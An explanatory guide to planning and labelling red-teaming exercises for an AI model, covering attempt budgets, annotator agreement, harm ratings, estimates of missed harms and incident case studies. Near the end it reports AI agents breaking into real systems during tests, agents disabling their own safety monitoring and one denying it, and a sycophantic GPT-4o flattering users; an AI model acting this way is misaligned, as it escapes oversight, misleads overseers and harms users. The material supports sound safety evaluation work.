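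The strongest argument for mixing methods is that the workers found different errors from those in the random sample. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on one set, it did badly on the other. Either method alone would have missed many real faults.

### A plan for 1,000 attempts

The household organiser has twenty red-teamers, who each make fifty attempts for an hourly wage. She could assign the harm for 700 of the 1,000 attempts and let the red-teamers choose it for the other 300.

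| Stage | Attempts | Per person | What the red-teamer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free, before seeing the list of harms | 100 | 5 | Everything |
| 2. Assigned, spread evenly | 480 | 24 | The topic |
| 3. Assigned by priority and experience | 220 | 11 on average | The topic and the approach |
| 4. Free, with a bonus | 200 | 10 | Everything |

The free attempts come first because a list of harms narrows what people think of, as the fault-tree experiments showed. Many of these early attempts will fail. Kim and colleagues' participants struggled until their first success and then improved quickly, so the organiser should focus on what people tried and give little weight to how often it worked.

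In stage 2, a program combines the six harm categories with two kinds of user (well-meaning or malicious) and two kinds of conversation (a direct question or a gradual approach). Each red-teamer tests all 24 combinations once. For example, a red-teamer given "debts and benefits; well-meaning; gradual" might invent a tenant who mentions the date on an official letter only in the fifth message.

Each category then gets 80 attempts, four from each person. Assuming the correlation of 0.1 used earlier for attempts by the same person, these are equivalent to 80 ÷ 1.3, or about 62 independent tests. That is just above the 59 needed to rule out a failure rate over 5% if there are no failures. If the organiser had given all 80 to two specialists, they would be equivalent to only about 16. Each combination gets just 20 attempts, so even a result with no failures would only rule out a failure rate over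 14%. If she added another parameter with three values, she would need three times as many attempts to keep 20 in each combination.

Specialists are more useful in stage 3. The organiser divides the 220 attempts in this stage among the harm categories, using the weights in her reference distribution, and gives each category to the people who know most about it, such as a pharmacist for medicines or a former claimant for benefits. She should report the results separately from stage 2, because specialists may find more failures in the same assistant.

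The 300 free attempts are for trying harms missing from the list. The less readily people would think of such a harm, the more attempts she needs. This table shows the harm people think of least often that the team would still have a 95% chance of trying at least once, with the same rough allowance for people repeating themselves.

| Free attempts | Rarest harm the team would probably reach |
|---|---|
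| 100 (20 people, 5 each) | 4.1% of free attempts |
| 300 (20 people, 15 each) | 2.4% |
| 500 (20 people, 25 each) | 2.0% |
| 300 (60 people, 5 each) | 1.4% |

Going from 100 to 300 helps considerably, but going from 300 to 500 gains very little and would leave only 20 attempts for stage 3. The organiser should spend any extra budget on more people for the free stages, ideally from outside the company and with different jobs and backgrounds. These figures don't apply to harms that nobody on the team would ever think of.

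In stage 4, she pays a bonus for the first confirmed failure of each new kind. Someone other than the red-teamer should decide whether a failure is new, based on whether it would cause a different sort of damage. Wrong eye drops for a parrot or a cat are one kind of failure, and a missed deadline for a rent appeal is another. The decision should come quickly, because Attenberg and colleagues found that workers who had to wait could not tell whether they were doing well. Any published failure rate should exclude the free attempts, because red-teamers will have chosen tasks where they expected the assistant to fail.

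The organiser should check the records while there are still attempts left to move. These signs would suggest that the plan is going wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts in stage 1 fit no category | The list is incomplete | Add a category and give it 80 attempts from stage 3 |
| People who strayed from the list in stage 1 stick to it in stage 4 | The assigned work has narrowed their ideas | Give the remaining free attempts to new people |
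| A colleague who reads only the conversation cannot tell which kind of user the instructions specified | The instructions are unclear or people are ignoring them | Shorten them, or drop a parameter |
| Most bonus claims are variations on earlier failures | The rule for what counts as new is too loose | Tighten it and show examples |
| Two or three people find nearly all the new kinds of failure | The rest of the team is too alike | Recruit from elsewhere |
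| One subject has many refusals or very short conversations | People find it upsetting | Reassign it to people who are willing, and offer support |

The last remedy can reduce the number of independent tests, and the organiser should plan for this in advance. If ten of the twenty red-teamers decline to test self-harm, the other ten could make eight attempts each and still reach 80. But because fewer people would be making more attempts each, those 80 would be equivalent to only about 47 independent tests. She would need about 130 attempts to get back to 59, and asking each person for 13 conversations about self-harm could well lead to more refusals. Recruiting a few more people who are willing to test it would be kinder and would probably reveal more faults.

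## Labelling responses and rating how harmful they are

A well-planned exercise can still produce misleading data if annotators label the results badly. They may miss a failure that doesn't look alarming, such as the answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, or rate a useless answer as dangerous because they dread its subject.

### Leaving "harmful" undefined

In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the red-teamers themselves saw two replies to each message and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these comparisons to train the preference model. Seeing two replies also doubled the red-teamers' chances of catching a failure. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective, so they relied on the red-teamers' own judgement.

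There is a case for letting workers decide what "harmful" means, since a company that writes the definition could leave out harms that embarrass it. But the resulting data mix different ideas of harm. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and one reply refuses with a string of insults while the other politely suggests a method. A worker who takes "harmful" to mean offensive will mark the insults as more harmful, while one who thinks about consequences will mark the method. The preference model learns from both choices with no record of the reasons or of how much worse one reply was, so a pair in which one reply is slightly ruder counts as much as a pair in which one reply could kill somebody.

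At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers later rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale, judging how well the red-teamer had got the assistant to "say something bad", a phrase just as open to interpretation.

### Measuring agreement

Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by chance. Suppose three annotators each label ten responses as harmful or harmless:

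| Annotators who chose "harmful" | Number of responses | Share of pairs of annotators who agree |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 100% |
| Two | 2 | 33% |
| One | 2 | 33% |
| None | 3 | 100% |

Averaged over the ten responses, observed agreement P is 73%. Half of the 30 labels are "harmful", so two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of the time. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

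κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

For the red-teamer and the three reviewers together, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer, who was rating her own attacks. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. The 0.32 figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the scale and treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 0 and a 4. If about 35% of the yes-or-no ratings were successes, the share red-teamers reported across all attacks, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two people agreed about 77% of the time.

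Kappa is hard to interpret when harm is rare. If each of the three annotators flagged one response out of ten, and each picked a different one, their raw agreement would rise to 80% but kappa would fall to −0.11. An organiser should therefore report raw agreement and the share of responses labelled harmful alongside kappa.

Agreement is also not accuracy. If all three annotators accept the ibuprofen answer, they agree perfectly and are all wrong.

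### Alarming answers that would not work

Some attacks in the 2022 data asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine. Ganguli and colleagues were not sure their workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the replies. Someone without that knowledge can see that the assistant complied, but not whether its instructions would work.

Automated judges can have the same difficulty. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) covers six of them, including StrongReject, which gives refusals a score of zero and rates other responses by how convincing and specific they are. A confident, detailed recipe might score highly on both even if it could never work.

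In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges give lower harm scores to instructions that don't work. They took answers to 200 harmful scientific questions and altered critical values, such as temperatures and concentrations, so that the procedures would fail. Scores from judges that gave a single overall score barely changed. Tone affected StrongReject's scores more than whether the instructions worked. Its scores fell by 15% when the values were altered, but by 54% when the researchers only added safety warnings and left the harmful content unchanged.

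The researchers' own method did better, with a 27% drop for the sabotaged answers. A language model first uses the question and reference material, but not the answer being rated, to write a ten-point checklist of what a workable answer would need. It then compares the answer with the checklist. An answer that lacks any essential step starts with a low rating for executability, or how workable the instructions are. A second rating, net-new risk, measures how much the answer adds to what people could easily find and piece together from public sources.

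Human specialists also agreed more on these narrower questions. Three doctoral researchers rated answers to 173 dangerous questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another statistic on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.57 for overall harm, 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk. The comparison is fairly convincing because the same people rated the same answers in all three ways. Agreement on the combined score was 0.83, but this overstates how much the specialists agreed, because the formula multiplies each specialist's ratings by the severity of the question, which is the same for all three.

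That formula can still overrate useless answers. It multiplies the question's severity, from 1 to 5, by the sum of the two ratings, each from 1 to 4, and divides by 8. A worthless answer to a question of severity 5 scores 5 × (1 + 1) / 8 = 1.25. A fully workable answer that adds nothing new gets the same score if the question has a severity of 2, since 2 × (4 + 1) / 8 = 1.25.

This is good evidence about AI judges and specialists, but the experiments did not include annotators without technical training. Such annotators would probably also overrate sabotaged instructions, but no one has measured how often.

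### Plausible answers that are wrong

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured the opposite error, overlooking bad advice, in lay people. The 96 participants saw medical questions with answers from doctors or from GPT-3, now a very old model. Four physicians had already sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Participants called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers, and were about equally willing to follow either. The low-accuracy group included answers that physicians had mostly marked "maybe", so some may have been incomplete rather than dangerous.

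Participants in a newer survey showed much better judgement. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 chatbot answers on problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Between 11% and 36% of participants rated each of the five inaccurate answers as accurate, with the highest share for an answer about a headache with disturbed vision. Of the participants, 27% rated the inaccurate answer about chest pain as accurate, and another 31% were neutral.

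These participants may have had an easier task than annotators do, because everyone saw three answers to each problem, two accurate and one not, and could notice when one contradicted the others. An annotator who reads a single conversation can't make that comparison. The researchers also had an AI system write the errors, and classified them without asking a clinician. The survey is a reason not to assume that lay annotators miss nearly everything, but 36% would still be a high error rate for labelling.

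Adding lay annotators helps only if most of them can spot the problem. Suppose three people label an answer independently and the majority decides. If each has a 36% chance of accepting a bad answer, the majority will accept it about 30% of the time, but if each has an 87% chance, that rises to about 95%.

An assistant can also harm people by how it treats them. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts and crowdworkers who labelled replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. This suggests that crowdworkers can mistake a dismissive reply for a kind one, though the 48% depends partly on how many of them read each reply, since a larger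 group is more likely to include one who disagrees.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest letting workers flag attacks that need an expert. That should work for attacks about bombs, because people know they don't understand explosives. It would probably miss the ibuprofen answer, since an annotator who sees nothing wrong has no reason to flag it. The organiser should send conversations to specialists by subject, whatever the first annotators think of them.

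She should also hide who wrote each answer. In another test by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know rated the two about the same. These were different groups of physicians, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference.

### When specialists disagree

Specialists work slowly: Li, Xiong and colleagues' annotators spent an average of almost an hour and a half on each scientific answer. At that rate, one specialist would need about 1,470 hours for the household team's 1,000 conversations. STAR's annotators spent 1,622 hours on 8,360 conversations, or about 12 minutes of labour per conversation.

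Specialists can also disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute training session. Real differences between the responses accounted for only 19% of the variation in ratings of the severity of potential harm, and 16% for its likelihood. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or encourage suicide.

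Those percentages would be low for any group of raters if most of the responses were about equally safe. Even for the most disputed kind of response, ratings were on average only about 0.6 points from the three psychiatrists' mean. But interviews showed that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" because they thought a high score required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When that psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one nearly always gave a 2, and the average of 3 matched neither psychiatrist's judgement.

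Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. That is true of disagreement over what a chatbot ought to say, but the organiser can still get consistent labels. She could ask both psychiatrists whether the response states that it comes from an AI, which they should answer the same way, and then set a policy on whether responses must say so.

A useful way to sort disagreements comes from *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), whose examples include disagreements between AI annotators. Each source of disagreement needs a different response:

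| Source of disagreement | Example | What the organiser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Labelling the user's question when the task was to label the answer | Correct the form or retrain the annotator |
| Policy ambiguity | An answer refuses a request but explains where to look | Write a rule for such cases |
| Value pluralism | People differ on whether frank information about sex is unsafe | Keep both labels and record who decided the policy |

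### Annotators from the targeted group

STAR, the Google DeepMind exercise that assigned attacks, also matched annotators to the topics of the conversations. Medical professionals labelled conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers labelled those about public affairs. When a red-teamer tried to draw out hatred or stereotypes about a group, members of that group normally labelled the result. Weidinger and colleagues also collected some labels from people outside the group for comparison.

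| Rule | Members who said the model broke it | Outsiders who said the model broke it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant when the rules are taken separately. The published figures also conflict. For outsiders on both rules together, the text gives 30% and an appendix gives 38%. In addition, 39% is lower than the outsiders' rate for either rule, which shouldn't happen when the two are pooled. The gap of nine percentage points for hate speech is more dependable, since the appendix gives a similar figure of ten. Most of the conversations had labels from only one of the two groups, so some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations.

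The written explanations suggest that members and outsiders differed in what they objected to, not only in how strict they were. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more likely to excuse a response because it included a disclaimer. A team with only one kind of annotator would miss some of these problems.

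Two annotators normally rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings. They report that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side, and often identified the word that caused the disagreement, such as "promotes" in a dispute over whether a story that describes a stereotype also promotes it. An organiser could use those explanations to improve the rules.

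Agreement remained moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts. Weidinger and colleagues did not test whether arbitration made the final labels more accurate. Two annotators could also reach opposite verdicts without triggering arbitration, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one point apart, too close to meet the threshold. The household organiser should call an arbitrator whenever the verdicts differ. It should also have a specialist check some of the conversations the annotators agreed on, since arbitration can't catch a mistake they share.

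### How the question changes the rating

The influenza estimates that Slovic and colleagues described, which varied so much with the wording of the question, came from an experiment by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Don MacGregor, in which 158 people judged how deadly 20 conditions were. Each person answered one of four versions of the question. The researchers then converted all the answers into deaths per 100,000 patients:

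| Question | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of every 100,000 patients die? | 393 | 487 | 13,011 |
| Given the number of patients, how many died? | 6 | 101 | 3,666 |
| For each patient who dies, how many survive? | 26 | 52 | 131 |
| Given the number of deaths, how many survived? | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 |
| Actual rate | 6 | 800 | 16,250 |

Depending on the version, people's answers made diabetes seem seven times as deadly as it was or one fifteenth as deadly. But they ranked the conditions similarly in every version, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. A second experiment with different people found a similar pattern, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for it.

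Annotators' ratings may be more useful for ranking responses than for estimating harm, and organisers should not compare ratings from differently worded forms. In the first experiment, group averages were most accurate when participants were told the number of patients and asked how many died. Even then, individual estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about ten.

Ratings also depend on whose harm annotators are asked to rate. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, annotators consistently rated content as more harmful to others than to themselves. If the question is only "Is this harmful?", an annotator could be rating harm to themselves or to others.

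### A rating form with separate questions

The household organiser can ask annotators to rate likelihood, severity, the number of people affected and reversibility separately, instead of giving a single harm score. A specialist first checks whether the advice is correct or the instructions would work. Annotators then rate the harm the answer could cause rather than the harm the user asked for.

Suppose one user asks for a chemical weapon, and the assistant supplies a menacing recipe. A chemist finds that it lacks an essential step and would produce nothing more dangerous than a mild irritant. Another user asks how long she has to appeal against a cut in her benefits. The assistant courteously tells her two months, but a benefits adviser confirms that the limit is one. On a five-point scale of overall harm, an annotator might well give the recipe a 5 and the date a 1. The separate questions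 produce a different picture, using invented figures:

| Question | Weapon recipe | Wrong appeal date |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: if 1,000 people received this answer, how many cases of harm would follow? | 2 | 150 |
| Severity: what would typically happen to the people harmed? | A minor skin burn | The loss of three months' benefits |
| Number affected: how many people would each case harm? | 1 | 2, the claimant and a child |
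| Reversibility: what would remain after a year of ordinary help? | Nothing | Some debt, unless the office accepts a late appeal |
| People harmed per 1,000 answers | 2 × 1 = 2 | 150 × 2 = 300 |

The wrong date is clearly worse on these figures, but the comparison depends heavily on what is assumed about the chemist. If one user in 1,000 could supply the missing step and went on to kill 50 people, the recipe would cause 50 deaths per 1,000 answers. Someone with that much knowledge might not need the recipe, so the specialist should also estimate how much the answer adds to what that person could already do.

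The form should record separately whether the assistant should have refused. It should have refused the weapon request, and the developer should fix that failure even though this recipe was useless, because the next one might work. The organiser should not ask annotators how often customers make each request, since she can find that in her logs or pilot. She should also set the extra weight for catastrophic or irreversible harm herself, so that annotators don't have to guess it.

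Raters may not judge two qualities separately, even when asked about each one. The psychiatrists' ratings for severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers how harmful and how actionable responses were, and saw no clear signal in the answers. The results in *SciHazard* may be better because whether a procedure works is partly a matter of fact, or because of the time the specialists spent on each answer.

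The organiser can test her annotators by planting about 40 altered responses among the real ones. In half, a specialist changes a dose or a date in a correct answer without changing the tone. In the other half, the specialist makes alarming instructions unworkable. Other annotators rate the original versions. If the wrong doses and dates get nearly the same ratings as the originals, the annotators are missing harm that the tone doesn't reveal, and she should send more of those conversations to specialists. If the likelihood ratings for the unworkable instructions stay high, the annotators are probably responding more to the subject than to the content, and she should not use their ratings to decide which failures to fix first.

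## Looking for harms that every tester missed

The organiser can learn about the harms her team tested from careful labelling, but not about the ones nobody thought of. She can estimate how many were missed by checking the overlap between the private lists she kept from the planning session.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch later. If two thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about two thirds of the fish in the lake.

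Suppose the organiser splits her eight contributors into two groups of four and pools the lists within each group. One group has named 40 harms and the other 30, and 20 harms appear on both lists. The first group therefore thought of 20 of the second group's 30 harms, or two thirds. If it also thought of two thirds of all harms, and those came to 40, there must be 60 in total. The Lincoln-Petersen formula does this in one step:

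N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of harms on both. The lists contain 50 different harms between them, so about ten are missing. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The result also depends on what counts as the same harm. One group may have written "wrong appeal date" and the other "bad advice about benefits". If a strict colleague accepts only 15 matches, the estimate rises to 80 harms, including 25 that both groups missed. If a lenient one accepts 25 matches, it falls to 48, including three that both missed. Two people should match the lists separately, and the organiser should report both estimates if they differ.

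### How shared bias hides the gap

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a harm no more likely to be on the other. That is rarely true of harms, because the ones that come easily to one group usually come easily to another. Suppose there are really 100 harms. Each team has a 60% chance of finding each of 60 easy ones, but only a 5% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones. On average, the results look like this:

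| | Easy harms | Hard harms | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Found by both teams | 21.6 | 0.1 | 21.7 |
| Found by at least one team | 50.4 | 3.9 | 54.3 |
| Found by neither team | 9.6 | 36.1 | 45.7 |

The formula gives 38 × 38 / 21.7, or about 67 harms in total. The organiser would conclude that the teams missed 12 or 13 harms, when they actually missed 46, most of them hard ones. More than half of each team's list also appears on the other's, and she could easily take this overlap as a sign that both lists are nearly complete.

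When two teams share the same bias, the estimate is roughly N / (1 + c²), where N is the true number of harms and c measures how unevenly they come to mind. To calculate c, divide the standard deviation of the chances of finding each harm by their average. If every harm were equally easy to find, c would be 0 and the estimate would be right. In this example c is 0.71, so the estimate is a third too low.

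Changing the second team changes the answer a great deal, even though there are still 100 harms:

| Second team | Harms it finds | Harms on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same bias as the first | 38 | 21.7 | 67 |
| Is equally likely to find any harm | 38 | 14.4 | 100 |
| Has the opposite bias, so it finds 60% of the hard harms and 5% of the easy ones | 27 | 3 | 342 |

The middle row shows that one unbiased list is enough, however biased the other is. Nobody is equally likely to think of every harm, but the randomly drawn cue cards from the planning session push people toward unusual combinations, so comparing one group's cue-card harms with a different group's blank-page harms should give a better estimate than comparing two blank-page lists. The total in the last row is far too high, but the team with the opposite bias is still the most useful to hire, because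 the two teams together find 62 harms instead of 54.

Keeping all eight lists separate helps too. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of missing harms from the number that exactly one person named (f₁) and the number that exactly two people named (f₂). With eight lists, that minimum is about ⅞ × f₁² / (2f₂). If eight people each had the chances in the example, they would find 73 of the 100 harms between them, and the formula would give a total of at least 87. This is closer to the true total, and it has the advantage of being stated as a minimum. The formula still cannot count harms that none of the eight would ever name, and even very different teams can miss the same harms, as the STAR comparison showed.

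A second search can help, as a case at Anthropic shows. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. An AI agent had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident only after they came across the set while preparing files for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

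If we treat the original search and the wide scan as two lists, the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no cases are missing. The wide scan is good evidence, mostly because of its size. But four cases are too few for the formula to be reliable, and both searches could have missed an incident of a kind that AI reviewers tend to overlook.

### What automated red-teaming inherits

An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for one conversation, but this speed may not help it find kinds of harm that people missed. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automated attackers have beaten people on several standard benchmarks, but argues that these results show only how well they search a list of harms that somebody else wrote. Improving a program's attacks on five categories, for example, will not reveal that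 a sixth is missing from the list.

Gaikwad compares this with the history of cryptography, where researchers spent years proving that the mathematics of their systems was sound. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from faulty installation, programming errors and careless procedures. Later, people with different training worked out secret keys from a device's power use or from how long its calculations took. More powerful attacks on the mathematics would not have revealed these weaknesses.

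Claims that automation widens coverage often refer to coverage of attack methods rather than harms. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) say that human testers can overlook some attack methods and that automation makes testing more comprehensive. But automation can test more methods without covering more kinds of harm. They also describe JailBench, a set of Chinese-language tests with its own taxonomy, which exposed weaknesses that English-centred datasets had missed.

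Gaikwad also ran a small experiment that tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Software translated the requests into five languages, and another model labelled each response safe or unsafe.

| Language | Unsafe responses to 50 standard requests | Unsafe responses to 25 requests with added context |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 |
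| Hindi | 2 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 |

The model gave unsafe responses to none of the 75 English requests and to 35 of the 375 requests (9.3%) in the other languages. The reported probability of so large a difference by chance is 0.0013. That calculation treats all 375 requests as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears. No speaker of the languages checked the labels, and Gaikwad acknowledges that mistakes by the labelling model could account for some of the difference. The experiment also tested only one model.

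A larger problem is that the experiment doesn't test the main argument. All six languages had the same list of harms, so the results show that a familiar harm can reappear in a new language, but not that the list lacked a harm. Also, once a person had decided to add the languages, an almost fully automated process found the failures. Gaikwad describes a fairer test, in which an automated attacker starts with an English-centred list. The argument would fail if the attacker found local harms as often as people who live with them do.

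Automation can fill gaps that a taxonomy already shows. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Their taxonomy classifies each violation by the rule the agent broke, the mistake behind it, the resulting harm and the source of the pressure to act unsafely. Some categories had very few examples in the existing records, so the researchers had a language model write more. It produced 512 unsafe examples, each paired with a nearly identical safe one. Of these, 328 targeted errors the monitor was making and 184 targeted the sparse categories.

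| Category | Growth in its share of unsafe examples |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in reporting what happened | 7.9 times |
| Losing track of the state of a task | 3.6 times |
| Unsafe responses to an incident | 3.2 times |
| Pressure from stored memory | 2.7 times |
| Pressure from another agent | 1.6 times |
| Environmental harm | Still almost no examples |
| Faulty or conflicting policies | Still almost no examples |

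This is a real improvement, and training on the new examples made the monitor better at catching violations without blocking more safe work. The procedure itself may have caused the gaps in the last two rows. The model began each example by writing the policy the agent had to follow, and a reviewer accepted the example only if the unsafe version broke that policy. An example in which the agent does harm by obeying a bad policy would have trouble passing that check. The same model wrote and reviewed the examples, so the reviewer probably shared some of the writer's blind spots.

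Gu and colleagues could see those two gaps because the taxonomy included both categories. An organiser could also ask a language model what her taxonomy lacks, and a current model might well suggest debts and benefits within seconds. She should treat its answer as one more list, and be careful about comparing it with a second model's answer, because models trained on much the same text may agree for the same reasons that similar people do.

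### Learning from real use

People who use the assistant for their own purposes don't work from the organiser's list at all. Their experience can reach her through the conversations they flag, through analysis of ordinary use, and through reports of incidents. Each of these would treat a wrong appeal date differently:

| Source | What it is good at finding | How it might reveal a wrong appeal date |
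|---|---|---|
| User flags | Mistakes that users notice and dislike | The user learns of the mistake and comes back to flag the answer |
| Analysis of real use | Patterns that nobody has reported | A reviewer compares the answer with the actual rule |
| Incident reports | Damage that happens after the conversation ends | A benefits adviser traces a client's loss to the assistant |

User flags are easy to collect and arrive quickly, but users won't flag a wrong answer that pleases them, and bystanders harmed by a user won't submit flags either.

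Analysts can look for harms without waiting for a complaint or naming the harms beforehand. OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, using only conversations from people whose settings allow it. The judges then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and the company groups the cases by theme. But if an assistant gives a woman the wrong appeal date in a friendly tone, she may thank it and leave happy, and the search would then miss her conversation.

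Privacy protections also limit what analysts can find. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations without personal details and group similar ones together. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, which makes it harder to identify a user but also hides harms that have happened to only a few people.

Incident reports can be used to trace the effects of a harm further than conversation logs can, though the public databases reflect the biases of news coverage. Outsiders sometimes find evidence that a company has not made public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly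 disclosed the episode, and 11 days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour.

A limited release can reveal problems before a system reaches the public. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. While a limited group used the model under monitoring, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-release tests "had not captured". The household company could similarly give its assistant to a hundred volunteers and have a pharmacist and a benefits adviser read what it tells them.

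### The flattering model of 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or far too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

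OpenAI's automated tests of the update's ability and behaviour had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although others covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy.

Staff who knew the models well also talked to the new version. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease, which nobody could measure, against good test results. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

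OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot. An overlap estimate would not have helped, because OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a concern but did not require models to pass a test for it.

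Another weakness of the checks was that the user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. OpenAI had added these ratings to its training signals, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like a model that agrees with them, so a fault that pleased users in training would also please them in the trial. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

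Psychological bias may have contributed, since a company that pictures danger as a criminal asking for a weapon could easily give less attention to a lonely person asking for reassurance. But other causes explain the failure at least as well. OpenAI had a more formal process for safety risks than for a model's personality. It had assessed several changes separately, and they may have caused trouble only in combination. It also says that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they did a year earlier, so a once-reasonable mix of tests could have become outdated.

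The testers' comments may also look more significant in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they had made similar comments about most of those updates, it would have been hard to justify holding back this one because of their comments alone. A company can find out how well such comments predict problems by recording them before every release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

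OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The system card for GPT-5, which came out that August, included results from a sycophancy test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also lists sycophancy among the subjects of its alignment assessment. When a company publishes enough detail about a failure in its product, other companies can therefore use it to fill gaps in their own tests.

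### The agent incidents of October 2026

Agents can cause harm through their actions as well as their words, so a taxonomy written for chat may leave out many important harms. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude on real websites and systems, and judged that the cases had done minimal damage. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One agent then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

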